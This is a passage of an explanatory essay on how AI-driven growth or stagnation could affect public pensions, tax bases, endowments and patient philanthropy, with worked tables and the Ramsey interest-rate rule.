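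Sweden's record gives the critics some support. Politicians altered the brake within a year of its first use, and the Center for Retirement Research's *The Swedish Pension System and the Economic Crisis* concluded that even automatic adjustments are open to political influence. Yet the politicians slowed the rule without scrapping it. Pensions still fell in 2010 and again in 2011, with an election in between, and the system has returned to surplus. Rules that cut gently and give notice have a better chance of surviving, which is another reason to prefer the damped ratio, though it has yet to face a crash with the ratio near 1.

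Raising pensions is much easier than cutting them. When the Swedish parliament considered the surplus rule, nobody submitted a motion against it. Governments that kept raising pensions in good years and hesitating to cut them in bad ones would eventually empty any buffer fund.

Britain's state pension shows what can happen when a rule moves in only one direction. Under the original triple lock, the pension rises each year by the highest of price inflation, wage growth and 2.5%. If prices rose by 1% a year and real wages stayed flat, the pension would gain 34% in purchasing power over twenty years, and workers whose real pay had not risen would cover the cost. The government overhauled the lock in 2026, but Vlandas (2026) argues in *Why the triple lock pension reform makes its political problem worse* that the new version still protects pensioners when growth stalls, and so gives governments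 little electoral reason to pursue growth.

Pensioners whose income rises and falls with wages have a reason to vote for growth that reaches workers. If AI enriched only the owners of capital, pensioners on the Swedish formula and the workers who fund their pensions would both fall behind. Together they make up most of the electorate, and they would probably want more than a third of the surplus in a buffer fund.

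## The case for relying on taxes instead of a fund

Those voters could elect a government that taxes the owners of capital and spends the money on pensions, even if the state has never owned shares. They would not have to wait for a buffer fund to share its surplus.

The best argument against saving up for long-term promises is that a parliament can wait to see who gets rich and then tax them. Trustees have to choose today which assets will do well over thirty years. If AI's profits go to private companies that the fund couldn't buy, or to the owners of land and power stations, the fund misses those profits.

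Switching to a fully funded pension is also expensive. Sweden's buffer fund covers less than a fifth of what the income pension owes. If Sweden wanted to back the whole debt with investments, today's workers would have to save the other 9,600 billion kronor while still paying for today's pensioners.

### Money in and money out

Without a fund, a pay-as-you-go system has to balance every year:

contribution rate × average wage × workers = average pension × pensioners

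If one of these five quantities changes, at least one other must change. American Social Security, the state pension for retired and disabled workers, works almost like this. It had 38 beneficiaries for every 100 workers in 2025 (Social Security Trustees, *2026 OASDI Trustees Report*, 2026). Its costs are 15.4% of taxable pay (Munnell, *Social Security's Financial Outlook*, 2026), so the average benefit is about 40% of average taxable earnings.

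A state doesn't have to fund pensions from wages alone. Suppose pensions cost 10% of wages today and wages are half of GDP. A 5% tax on all income would then cover the same cost. The table shows the tax rate needed to pay for pensions thirty years from now on each of the four invented paths, if the numbers of workers and pensioners stay the same.

| | Stagnation | Ordinary | Fast and shared | Fast, flat wages |
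|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-linked pension, tax on wages | 10% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Price-linked pension, tax on all income | 5% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Wage-linked pension, tax on wages | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Wage-linked pension, tax on all income | 5% | 4.3% | 5% | 0.1% |
| GDP-linked pension, tax on wages | 10% | 11.6% | 10% | 662% |
| GDP-linked pension, tax on all income | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

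A tax on all income never has to rise above 5%, whatever the state has promised. No mix of bonds and shares could pay even the wage-linked promise in full on every economic path. A tax on wages does nearly as well, but it cannot pay a GDP-linked pension if output soars and wages don't.

As the population ages, the Trustees expect the number of workers per beneficiary to fall from 2.6 to 1.9 by 2075, which would raise every rate in the table by more than a third. In stagnation the tax on wages would then be about 14%.

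### When wages become a smaller share of output

The national wage bill is the average wage times the number of workers, which equals the labour share times GDP. If the labour share falls from 52% to 40%, a payroll contribution at an unchanged rate raises 23% less as a share of GDP, but if GDP is also 30% larger than it would have been, it raises the same amount of money. According to ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the tax base is unlikely to erode because displaced workers will find new jobs.

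Whether such a fall would hurt the pension system depends on growth, employment and indexation. For a system whose contributions exactly cover its pensions at first, the table shows how much of the pension cost contributions cover after the labour share has fallen to 40%.

| | Price-linked | Wage-linked | GDP-linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP unchanged, everyone keeps a job | 77% | 100% | 77% |
| GDP 30% larger, everyone keeps a job | 100% | 100% | 77% |
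| GDP 30% larger, a fifth of workers lose their jobs | 100% | 80% | 77% |

In the wage-linked column, a 23% pay cut does not weaken the system's finances, because pensions fall with pay. In the last row, the remaining workers share the same wage bill, so their average pay is 25% higher. Pensions rise with it, but no extra money comes in. A wage-linked system can therefore stay solvent with low wages but not with mass unemployment, and the people who lost their jobs would need support as well.

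Payroll contributions are also a poor investment for the people who pay them if wages stall. In the long run, a pay-as-you-go system can give its members a return equal to the growth of whatever it taxes. On the path with flat wages, that return is zero while shares earn 15% a year, so young workers would have good reason to ask why their money wasn't in shares. If the system taxed all income instead, its return would follow GDP growth, and most of that complaint would disappear.

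### Benefits that follow wages, then prices

An American's first Social Security benefit depends on past wage growth, but later increases only match prices. Faster growth therefore lowers the system's cost relative to GDP, as Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) explain in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*

When pensions rise with prices, faster real wage growth lowers the contribution rate needed to fund them. As a simplified example, suppose each pension starts at 40% of the average wage and then rises with prices for twenty years, and there are 1.9 workers for each pensioner. If real wages are flat, the system needs contributions of 21% of pay. If they grow by 1.14% a year, as the Social Security Trustees assume, it needs 19%. At 5% growth it needs 14%, and at 15% it needs 8%. Real wage growth of about 6.5% a year would bring the rate down to 12.4%,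 the current American payroll tax for Social Security.

The saving comes from paying pensioners less. If wages grow by 5% a year, someone in the twentieth year of retirement draws 16% of the average wage instead of 40%.

Dynan and colleagues find the same thing in the whole federal budget. They assume AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth in most of the private economy and that everyone's income rises in proportion. After thirty years, GDP is 16% larger than it would otherwise be, and federal debt is lower by 39% of GDP. Higher tax revenue accounts for only 2 points of that reduction. About 30 points come from benefits and other spending growing more slowly than the economy.

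They doubt this would last, since politicians have kept much federal spending roughly stable relative to GDP for decades. If voters insisted that pensions keep up with a boom, most of the saving would disappear. In their harshest scenario, productivity growth is one percentage point faster, 6% of workers lose their jobs and all the extra income goes to rich owners of capital. The growth would then add nothing to payroll tax revenue.

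### The 2026 American projections

Under the Social Security Trustees' main assumptions, the fund that pays retirement benefits runs out in late 2032, and that year's income would cover 78% of the benefits due. If Congress let the retirement and disability funds pool their reserves, the money would last until 2034, and income would then cover 83%. The Trustees put the combined reserves at $2,561 billion at the end of 2025, about a year and a half of payments. Social Security was never close to being funded the way a company pension scheme is.

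Payroll taxes would keep coming in after the reserves ran out, but the law does not let the funds borrow to cover the shortfall. Munnell calculates that the benefit of a typical person retiring at 65 would immediately drop from about 36% of earlier earnings to about 29%.

Over 75 years, the gap between Social Security's income and promised benefits is 4.42% of taxable pay. Shin (2026), in *Social Security Outlook, June 2026*, estimates it at 4.65%, using the Penn Wharton Budget Model, which simulates individual careers and families instead of starting from national totals. Closing the 4.65% gap through the payroll tax alone would mean raising the rate from 12.4% to 17.1% immediately.

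The two methods are very different, so their agreement is good evidence that ageing has created a real shortfall. But it is almost no evidence about the effects of AI, because both methods assume that average wages grow by 3.7% or 3.8% a year before adjusting for inflation. The Trustees' main projection assumes productivity growth of 1.63% a year, unemployment of 4.5% and no change in workers' share of GDP, according to the Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026). Even the optimistic projection assumes productivity growth of only 1.93%.

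Munnell notes that the officials behind these assumptions thought it was too early to know how AI would affect productivity. The Trustees still raised their forecast of productivity growth over the next decade slightly, to 1.62% a year, which narrowed the 75-year gap by 0.10% of pay. The Congressional Budget Office expects 1.3%. It expects AI to add only a tenth of a percentage point a year to productivity growth in the private non-farm economy.

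AI could also shrink the tax base even if the labour share stayed the same. In 2026 workers and employers pay no Social Security tax on wages above $184,500, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Social Security and the Vanishing Paycheck*. The Trustees assume 82.5% of earnings will stay under this cap. If AI raised pay mainly for people already above it, total wages could grow quickly while revenue from this tax barely rose.

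### Two models of automation and pensions

In *Public pensions in the age of automation*, Gustafsson and Lanot (2025), economists at Umeå University in Sweden, ask whether automation should make state pensions larger or smaller. They simulate an economy in which generations overlap and people decide how long to train, how much to save and when to retire. They model automation in two ways. In one, machines mainly make skilled workers more productive, and in the other, machines also take over tasks that people used to do.

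In both versions of Gustafsson and Lanot (2024), the gains from automation come as higher returns on savings, which go mostly to skilled workers, who depend less on the state pension. The best size for the state pension is larger when the model counts the people whom machines displace. That supports the case for taxes, though a redistributive pension can also widen the gap in private savings. In the first version, Gustafsson and Lanot also reported that growth from automation gave no reason to change the pension's size, but they left this out of the revised abstract. The economy in their model is closed, so savings can't move abroad to avoid tax.

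In *The decline of labor income is another challenge for public pensions*, Diaz Saavedra and Diaz-Gimenez (2025) simulate Spain with a constant labour share and with one that falls from 52% in 2018 to 40% in 2060. When the share falls, contributions fall immediately, but spending takes decades to follow because a Spanish pension depends on the last 25 years of earnings.

Their example is a 45-year-old whose pay drops from €40,000 to €35,000. Contributions fall by 12.5% immediately, but the pension is about 22 years away. If everyone's pay fell by the same proportion, people who retired ten years later would have averaged €38,000, so their pensions would be only 5% lower, and those who had already retired would lose nothing. A state can borrow to get through this period, but Spain starts from a weak position. Even without a fall in the labour share, IESE, the business school where Diaz-Gimenez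 teaches, expects the pension deficit to reach 6% of GDP in 2050.

The study assumes that the labour share falls and does not forecast AI's effect on it. If AI caused the fall, it would presumably raise output as well. Spanish growth would need to be about 0.6 percentage points a year higher from 2018 to 2060 for contributions to hold their value in money. That is more than the extra growth in Dynan and colleagues' first scenario, so a modest AI boom that mostly benefited capital could leave Spain worse off than no boom.

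The two Spanish economists want a Swedish-style formula together with compulsory investment accounts, rather than pensions paid for by taxes alone. In their earlier paper, *Public pensions reforms*, Díaz-Giménez and Díaz-Saavedra (2024) found that a well-designed pay-as-you-go system can greatly outperform the present ones, but that voters are likely to overturn reforms that cut retirement incomes soon after they start.

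### Taxing consumption, then machines

If wages fade, a government needs something else to tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out what that should be. They start with the most that a tax on labour could ever raise as a share of output, which is

s / (1 + εs)

where s is the labour share and ε measures how much people cut their work when its reward falls. With ε at one half, the limit is 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, 33% when it is 40% and under 10% when it is 10%. Reaching these limits would take tax rates of 77%, 83% and 95%, so the practical limits are much lower.

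They therefore recommend consumption taxes while people still do most of the spending. A consumption tax falls on everyone who spends, whether the money came from wages, dividends or a sale of shares. A constant 25% consumption tax is equivalent to a 20% tax on all wages plus a one-time 20% tax on all existing wealth.

A consumption tax also does not reduce the return on saving. Someone with 100 can buy goods worth 80 today after paying the tax, or invest at 10% and buy goods worth 88 next year, so waiting still earns 10%. A 50% tax on investment income would cut that return to 5%, and people would invest less.

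Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace every tax in the United States. Social Security alone costs about 5.3% of GDP now and should reach about 6.8%, according to Munnell. Since consumption is about two thirds of GDP, a consumption tax of 8%, rising to 10%, would cover that cost. Pensioners would pay the tax too, and the government would have to return some of the money to them through price indexation.

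Consumption taxes stop working if AI systems come to own most capital and reinvest what they earn, or if a few owners have so much that they spend hardly any of it. Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing the AI systems' capital directly. They compare this capital to a growing tree. Harvesting too much each year slows its growth, while harvesting too little leaves people needlessly poor.

In the simplest version of the model, the best yearly tax on capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%, however fast the capital grows. If people care more about keeping consumption even over time and capital yields 20% a year, the best rate is about 11%. The 11% tax at first raises nearly three times as much as the 4% tax, but the capital then grows by about 7% a year instead of 15%, so the lower tax raises more after about 13 years.

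The state faces the same spending problem as an endowment, except that it doesn't own the assets. The model assumes that a government can still collect taxes from machines that own all the economy's capital, and the best tax rate would not matter if it couldn't.

### Robot taxes, public funds and windfall clauses

Korinek and Lockwood see little merit in robot taxes for now. A yearly charge on each robot is a tax on capital, so firms would buy fewer robots and produce less. Taxes on computing power would have the same effect. They would rather use an ordinary sales tax on the robot services and AI output that households buy, and exempt business purchases. Taxes on the robots themselves become important only once the income from robots no longer reaches human consumers.

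There is an exception for a government that wants to slow job losses. A robot tax can push inventors towards machines that help workers, and this may be worth some lost output if redistributing income is costly. The method stops working once human labour has lost most of its value.

They are more enthusiastic about taxing rents, the income above what an owner needs to stay in business. A tax on unimproved land doesn't reduce the amount of land. Taxing monopoly profits, including those of dominant AI companies, has a similar advantage, but tax officials would have to separate these profits from a fair reward for taking a risk.

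They still see a role for a fund alongside taxes. They recommend that governments buy stakes in AI companies early, because the returns rise just when taxes on labour fail, and buying stakes doesn't discourage investment. They also favour windfall clauses, in which AI companies promise in advance to share exceptional profits. These are voluntary, so a pension system could hardly count on them.

### Can the state collect?

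Profits can move abroad more easily than workers can. In a paper for the Windfall Trust, *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, Ieong, Saputra and colleagues simulate an average rich country under six sets of assumptions. Over ten years, tax revenue ranges from roughly flat to 15% lower. With support for displaced workers included, the worst loss is 28%. Income moves from wages, which governments tax heavily, to profits, which they tax lightly, and many of the companies earning those profits are foreign. Some of the gains reach people as cheaper or free services, which bring in no tax.

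A country can collect consumption taxes on what its residents buy, even when the seller is foreign. If AI makes goods cheaper, price-linked pensions also cost less to pay. But a small country can't tax the profits that a foreign AI company earns elsewhere, whereas its fund can own shares in the company. For Norway or Sweden, this is a strong reason to keep a fund even with an excellent tax system.

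Displaced workers would also spend less, and rich owners save much of their income. In Korinek and Suh's model, households save 56% of output during the boom. If consumption is only 44% of GDP, the consumption tax that replaces all American taxes would have to rise from 37.5% to 57%. A state could still easily pay price-linked pensions if the economy had grown several times over, but it would struggle to raise pensions in line with GDP.

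Pensioners may also lose political protection if their money comes from general taxes. Franklin Roosevelt defended payroll contributions by arguing that people who had paid them would feel entitled to their pensions, and no later politician could take the programme away. A pension paid from general revenue competes for money every year with hospitals and defence. But the American contributions also limit what Social Security can pay, so the separate funding that protects the programme would also cut retirement benefits by 22% in 2032.

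Congress has so far changed Social Security's rules in time. Nuñez (2026), in *"Will Social Security Run Out?" Is the Wrong Question*, writes that Americans were as alarmed about the program in 1981 as they are now, and that the 1983 reforms then built up the reserves that are now running down. Congress had also extended the program to more kinds of jobs several times since 1950. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *1983 v 2032*, the system's future depends less on a shock such as AI than on how well politicians manage it.

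Past reforms are less reassuring about an economy in which wages hardly matter, because they mostly required workers to pay more for benefits that workers would receive. Taxing AI's owners would mean taking money from a small group with unusual wealth and influence, possibly after they had become hard to tax. A fund that had bought shares earlier would already receive some of AI's income, although a government short of money could raid the fund too.

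## The case for spending sooner, and the case for waiting

A fund that has spent its money can't be raided or ruined by a crash. Some donors conclude that it is safer not to try to last forever, so they set a closing date, spend everything by then and leave later problems to later donors. Others think philanthropists already spend too fast, and want to leave money growing for decades or even centuries. Pension funds have little choice about timing because they must pay when their members retire, but foundations, endowments and governments with savings can choose.

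### What a closing date does to payments

Suppose a fund of 100 pays out the same sum, after inflation, at the start of every year. The table shows the most it can pay each year if it closes after twenty years and if it has to last forever. The returns are those of shares and inflation-linked bonds on the invented paths.

| Real return a year | Closes after 20 years | Lasts for ever |
|---|---|---|
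| −1% (shares, stagnation) | 4.5 | 0 |
| 1.5% (inflation-linked bonds) | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| 5% (shares, ordinary path) | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| 15% (shares, both fast paths) | 13.9 | 13.0 |

A closing date matters most when returns are low. In stagnation, a fund with a closing date can still pay 4.5 a year, while a fund meant to last forever can't sustain any fixed payment. In a boom, a closing date adds very little to what a fund can pay each year.

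A twenty-year fund can also buy bonds that mature in each year of its life and lock in 5.7 a year. Most perpetual endowments pay less, with no guarantee. The fund's trustees would not have to guess how AI will affect share returns, but they would still be exposed to rising wages. If wages grew 15% a year, the last payment would buy about a fourteenth of the work that the first one bought, so trustees who feared that should spend more in the early years.

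### Foundations that plan to close

Chuck Feeney, who made his fortune in duty-free shops, gave away about $8 billion through Atlantic Philanthropies, which closed in 2020. In *My new deadline*, Bill Gates calls Feeney a hero whose idea of "giving while living" shaped his own thinking. The Gates Foundation's first charter had it closing several decades after its founders' deaths, but in 2025 Gates moved the date to 31 December 2045. He expects the foundation to spend more than $200 billion by then, double what it gave away in its first 25 years.

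Gates argues that there are too many urgent problems to hold money back, and that a firm closing date gives the foundation's partners more certainty. He hopes polio, malaria and measles will be gone by then. Eradication is probably the strongest argument for spending early, because once a disease is gone nobody has to pay to fight it. Rich countries are also cutting their aid budgets by tens of billions of dollars, so a grant made now fills a larger gap.

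A closing date doesn't keep running costs down by itself. The Gates Foundation (2026) set its yearly payout at $9 billion and capped operating costs at $1.25 billion, about 14% of the budget, because those costs were heading for 18% by the end of the decade. It plans to cut up to 500 of its 2,375 positions by 2030. The foundation will never be insolvent, but its closing date means that health programmes that depend on it will have to replace up to $9 billion a year in 2046.

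### Why save for people who will be richer?

Hansmann (1990), in *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?*, made the classic argument against saving for ever. Every dollar a university adds to its endowment is a dollar it doesn't spend on today's students and research. Trustees usually justify this as fairness to later generations, but later students will on average be richer than today's, so saving transfers money from a poorer group to a richer one. A fair university would instead borrow now and repay the debt out of higher tuition later, at least until newer universities without debts began to undercut it.

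Explosive growth would make this argument much stronger. If income per person grows 2% a year, people thirty years from now will be 1.8 times as rich as people today. If it grows 15% a year, they will be 66 times as rich, and a university would find it hard to justify saving for them to a student who can't afford its fees now. The argument fails if output soars but wages don't, because future students from families that live on wages would be no richer than today's.

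Hansmann allowed one defence of saving, that it can be efficient. Endowments had earned about 4% a year after inflation while incomes grew about 2%. At those rates, a dollar grows to nearly four in 35 years while incomes double. If a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, saving it does about twice as much good as spending it now. Hansmann wanted trustees to weigh that gain against the unfairness of giving to a richer generation, and he doubted that moving wealth between generations was a university's job.

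Hansmann also argued that if education will cost more later, people should buy more of it now. Trustees often draw the opposite conclusion and say that rising costs require them to save more. But teaching and research are themselves investments, so a university that saves is betting that shares will earn a higher return. New technology might also make some other form of instruction more effective, leaving the university with savings for a kind of education few people want, and that risk looks larger now than it did in 1990.

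His appendix tests the standard rule of spending the endowment's real return every year. In his model, a student's welfare depends on income minus the cost of education plus the subsidy from the endowment. No combination of positive incomes, costs, endowment and returns makes a constant payout the best plan for every generation. Depending on the numbers, the university should spend either more or less than the return today.

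Protection against hard times is the reason for endowments that best withstands Hansmann's criticism, but trustees have to be willing to spend the money. In 1986 Yale's endowment was 4.4 times its budget, and federal money paid for about a quarter of that budget. Hansmann calculated that the endowment could replace the federal money for twenty years, or for about eight if Yale could spend only the unrestricted part. Yet in the 1970s, when Yale's budget stopped growing in real terms, its withdrawals net of new gifts averaged only 2.2% a year, less than half of what it thought the endowment earned. Tait (2025), in *Revisiting Henry Hansmann*, thinks this reason has become stronger now that the federal government is withholding money from universities, and wants universities to spend more from their endowments.

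Habit may explain much of the rest. In *Forever is a Long Time*, Thelin and Trollinger (2010) use the history of American universities to challenge the belief that endowments must be perpetual. Hansmann noticed that most trustees of large foundations behaved as if they were forbidden to spend the capital, though few founders had forbidden it. He suspected that trustees, who mostly come from business, look after the endowment because it is easier to measure than good teaching.

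### The case for patience

Philip Trammell, co-author of the growth survey discussed in the first section, thinks donors should consider waiting much longer than a human lifetime. He gives his reasons in an interview, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). Money compounds, so $1,000 that earns 5% a year becomes about $17 million in two centuries. Later donors will also know more. Nobody in 1820 could have given anti-malarial bed nets, which did not exist. And the present is unlikely to be the moment when money can do the most good, just as a person in need you pass on the street is unlikely to be the one your money would help most.

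Trammell uses land to show how little a patient buyer has to pay for returns in the distant future. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as buying the land outright. Someone who buys the land and sells the lease therefore pays about 10% of the purchase price for everything the land will yield after the first century, which implies a market discount rate of about 2.3% a year.

Economists say people have pure time preference, a form of impatience, if they value a benefit less merely because it comes later. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models funders who support the same cause but differ in their patience. In the simplest cases, patient funders spend nothing early and impatient ones spend nothing later. The impatient funders gain from moving first, but a patient funder can still gain a great deal from patience, especially if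 it has a small share of the total money.

Patient donors should therefore hold on to their money through many emergencies. When COVID-19 arrived, Trammell thought they should probably keep waiting, because most of the damage would come within a few years and governments were already willing to pay. He would save the money for crises with unusually long-lasting effects.

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, put the idea into practice by launching the Patient Philanthropy Fund with $1 million (Hoeijmakers 2021, *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*). The fund now holds about $3.2 million and gives away less than 1% a year. Its only grant in 2025 was $5,393 to METR, an organisation that measures how fast AI is advancing. The fund's managers evidently didn't think fast AI progress had yet become the emergency they were saving for.

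The Patient Philanthropy Fund is meant to become independent when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million by then. At 7% a year it would have about $4.6 million in 2031, so reaching either threshold will take new donors as well as investment returns. The charity Giving What We Can explains in *Patient Philanthropy Fund* that it no longer recommends the fund because it now relies only on evaluators it has investigated and chosen. The change is not a judgement on the fund itself.

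### Two objections to waiting

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, asks why the donor, rather than the recipients, should do the waiting. If a donor gave poor people $10 billion today, the recipients could put it in the same index fund and own the same $8.7 trillion a century later. If they would rather spend it on food and medicine, spending presumably helps them more. Trammell replies that people care too little about their own and their descendants' futures, so donors should be more patient than recipients would like. Anyone who finds that reply paternalistic will reject much of the case for waiting.

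Bouchard also argues that the cost of saving a life could rise faster than investments grow. Today $10 billion could save about 1.8 million lives at $5,500 each. If the money were invested for a century at 7% a year, it might save only 1.2 million, assuming the poorest countries had become as rich as the United States is now and saving a life cost $7.5 million. That cost would have risen about 7.5% a year. If the 7% return includes 2% inflation, as quoted stock-market returns often do, the money would save only about 160,000 lives.

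The example assumes very fast catch-up growth, and Trammell's case doesn't depend on waiting exactly a hundred years. He argues that until patient donors provide a large share of the money, giving at some later date will be better than giving today. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* makes a narrower claim about giving cash to the world's poor. Real income at the 10th percentile has grown about 2.6% a year over 35 years, while shares have returned about 5.2% a year over 125 years. At those rates, if a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, each year of waiting makes a gift about 2.5% more useful.

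Whether to spend sooner or wait depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. The charity evaluator GiveWell sometimes assumes that a dollar is worth only a third as much to someone twice as rich. On that assumption, the yearly gain from waiting falls to about 1%, and a 1% yearly chance of losing the fund would cancel that gain.

### How much risk a waiting fund can take

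A fund can lose its money to war, confiscation, fraud or trustees who forget what it was for. If r is the return, c the yearly growth in the cost of doing good and p the yearly chance of losing everything, a year's wait multiplies the good a donor can expect to do by

(1 + r)(1 − p) / (1 + c)

Waiting is better if the result is above 1, which roughly means that the return exceeds the growth in costs plus the chance of loss. With a 7% return and costs rising 4%, a 2% chance of loss favours waiting by about 0.8% a year, while a 4% chance favours spending now by about 1.2%. The break-even chance is 2.8%.

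Over fifty years, money set aside does on average 1.5 times as much good as money spent today if the annual chance of loss is 2%, but about half as much if it is 4%. Nobody can measure such a chance to within two percentage points. These averages include cases where the fund is lost, and even at 2% a year there is a 64% chance of that happening within the fifty years. The 8% top tax rate that Congress now charges on endowment returns would shrink the 0.8% advantage of waiting to 0.3%.

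The law may prevent an institution from waiting, even if the arithmetic favors it. American private foundations have to spend at least 5% of their investment assets each year, though universities do not. Bouchard cites the philosopher David Thorstad's observation that patient philanthropy is illegal in most Western democracies, and expects the rest to ban it if such funds became very rich.

### How each growth path changes the terms

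*Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) studies the choice between spending sooner and waiting when costs, interest rates and discount rates all change together, as they would if AI transformed the economy. The four invented paths simplify this choice by assuming that the cost of doing good follows wages, as it does for a charity that mostly pays nurses or teachers, and that the fund holds only shares.

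| | Stagnation | Ordinary | Fast and shared | Fast, flat wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return on shares a year | −1% | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| Growth in costs a year | 0% | 1.5% | 15% | 0% |
| Highest chance of loss at which waiting pays | none | 3.3% | 0% | 13% |
| Average work that 100 buys after 30 years, with a 2% chance of loss | 40 | 151 | 55 | 3,612 |

In stagnation the donor should spend now. When growth is fast and shared, the fund only keeps pace with its costs, so any risk of loss is a reason to spend sooner. The case for spending sooner is even stronger if the money goes as cash to people whose incomes grow 15% a year. On GiveWell's assumption, the fund would then do about a twelfth as much good after thirty years as it would today, even if it were certain to survive.

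Waiting does far more good than spending now if shares boom and wages stay flat. If the only alternative were stagnation, a 1.7% chance of that boom would be enough for waiting to do more good on average. But almost all of that average comes from one unlikely path, on which other shareholders would also be 66 times as rich. If they gave generously, or a government taxed them, many of the best uses for the money would already be funded. To justify waiting, a donor therefore has to expect both that AI will enrich the owners of capital and that those owners will share little of it.

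### Buying AI shares to have money when it matters

A fund that waits to spend until money matters most should also want to be rich then. A foundation that plans to help workers who lose their jobs to AI will need the most money if AI advances quickly, which is probably also when AI companies' shares would do well. Donors call buying shares for this reason "mission hedging."

Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. A diversified portfolio turns 100 into 150 either way, while AI shares turn it into 250 if progress is fast and 20 if it is slow. The AI shares are worth less on average, at 135, but they are the better choice if a dollar does more than 1.3 times as much good when progress is fast as when it is slow. If the shares follow AI progress less closely, and end at 190 when it is fast and 80 when it is slow, their average is the same but the threshold rises to 1.75.

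The results of a model published in 2022 weigh against mission hedging under most of the assumptions tested. The model considers where a donor should move a small amount of money now held in one company's shares. Across industries, the correlation between share prices and revenue was about 0.2, where 1 would mean that they moved in step. The correlation between semiconductor shares and AI test scores was 0.17, barely above the 0.15 for the S&P 500, a broad index of American shares.

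Whether hedging is the better choice depends partly on how volatile AI progress is. At a volatility of 20% a year, hedging beats a global portfolio of shares and bonds once the correlation reaches 0.25. At 10%, the correlation has to reach 0.5, the highest the modeller thought achievable. Hedging always lost to a portfolio the modeller expected to beat the market, and in a version where money compounds until AGI arrives, it did not come out ahead with any reasonable inputs.

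Much of that result comes from borrowing. In the model, the donor can borrow to buy more of the diversified portfolio until its volatility reaches 30%. The modelled return is then about 12% a year, compared with 8% for AI shares at the same volatility. Reaching 30% with the global portfolio would require borrowing more than twice the fund's own money, which few trustees would try after the gilt crisis. The modeller accepts that investors who can't borrow should probably hedge, so the model is weak evidence against hedging for an ordinary foundation.

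The estimates are also several years old, and endowments with stakes in AI companies have since made very large gains while AI advanced quickly. An institution holding AI shares as a hedge would hope for this, but one good year can't establish a correlation. Buying the shares might also help AI companies move faster, and if AI took off over a few weeks, the institution would have no time to sell them and spend the money.

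Many other donors would become rich at the same time as the hedger, so each of the hedger's dollars would do less good. Coefficient Giving increased a pledge to $1 billion in August 2026, "banking on an AI windfall", according to a *Chronicle of Philanthropy* headline listed by Founders Pledge. Hedging makes most sense for causes that such donors are likely to neglect.

### Grants can end, but pensions can't

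A foundation owes only the grants it has already promised, so it can pay those and close. A university has less freedom because donors' restrictions last for ever unless a court agrees that the original terms have become impossible, impracticable, wasteful or illegal, as Tait explains in *The Political Economy of Elite Endowments*. Only about a quarter of Yale's endowment, and of Stanford's, is unrestricted. Universities have more freedom over quasi endowment, which is money they chose to save without a donor requiring it. This made up 34% of the average university's endowment in 1985, according to Hansmann, and trustees could set a date by which to spend it all while keeping the rest of the endowment for ever.

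A pension fund that closes to new members still owes a pension to everyone who has earned one. It can pay an insurer to take over these promises, but the insurer must then pay the members. Hansmann's argument doesn't help a pension fund, because a pensioner's claim doesn't shrink when younger people become richer.

Citizens will still need pensions and hospitals after their government has spent its savings. If Norway ran down its fund by 2046, expecting later Norwegians to be richer, they would have to raise the equivalent of a quarter of today's budget some other way. That would be easy after a boom that the state could tax, but very hard after twenty years of stagnation.

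## Will AI raise interest rates, and do bond prices already show it?

A pension fund has to hold assets for decades, and it usually holds long bonds to cover fixed promises. If AI pushes interest rates up sharply, a fund that bought long bonds with borrowed money, or without promises to match them, could lose most of what it paid. If AI pushes rates down, a fund that put off buying will have to pay far more to cover its promises.

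### What makes people willing to lend

Lenders require interest for three reasons. They are impatient (ρ), there is a yearly risk of a catastrophe that leaves nobody to collect the debt (δ), and they may expect to be richer later, when an extra dollar will be worth less to them. The third part depends on growth, g, and on the smoothing weight, θ, which measures how much the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If θ is 1, a person who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much, and if θ is 2, a quarter as much.

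A dollar lent today returns 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the real interest rate. Lending is just worthwhile when

1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^θ / (1 − δ)

and for small numbers this is close to

r = ρ + δ + θg

Economists call this the Ramsey rule. With impatience at 1%, a smoothing weight of 1 and no risk of catastrophe, 2% growth gives a real interest rate of 3%, and 15% growth gives 16%. In an online post, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used the same values and calculated that 30% growth would mean a rate of 31%.

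Economists' estimates of the smoothing weight range from 0.5 to 5, which at 15% growth gives rates from 8.5% to 76%. The top of the range is hard to believe because it implies a real rate of 11% in ordinary times, and real rates never went above 5% in the data that Chow and his co-authors collected.

Expecting a catastrophe that kills everyone raises real interest rates just as expecting a boom does, because people have little reason to save if they think they will soon be dead or much richer. A 13% yearly risk of extinction adds 13 percentage points to rates, as does a rise in expected growth from 2% to 15%. High real rates would therefore show that investors expected drastic change, but not whether they expected a boom or a catastrophe.

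### Why uncertainty lowers rates

People who don't know how rich they will be save more, in case things go badly. If growth varies with variance v, the rule becomes

r = ρ + δ + θg − ½θ²v

With a smoothing weight of 1, the last term is only 0.02 percentage points if growth typically differs from its average by 2 points, and 2 percentage points if growth typically differs by 20.

The effect is much larger when people are unsure which path the economy will take for decades. Suppose investors see some chance that everyone's spending will grow by 15% a year for the next thirty years. That boom would make them 66 times as rich, so the money from a bond would hardly matter to them. Almost all of the bond's value comes from the cases where the boom never happens. The table applies the rule to a thirty-year bond, again with impatience at 1% and a smoothing weight of 1.

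| Chance of the boom | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty-year real rate if growth is otherwise 2% | 3.0% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
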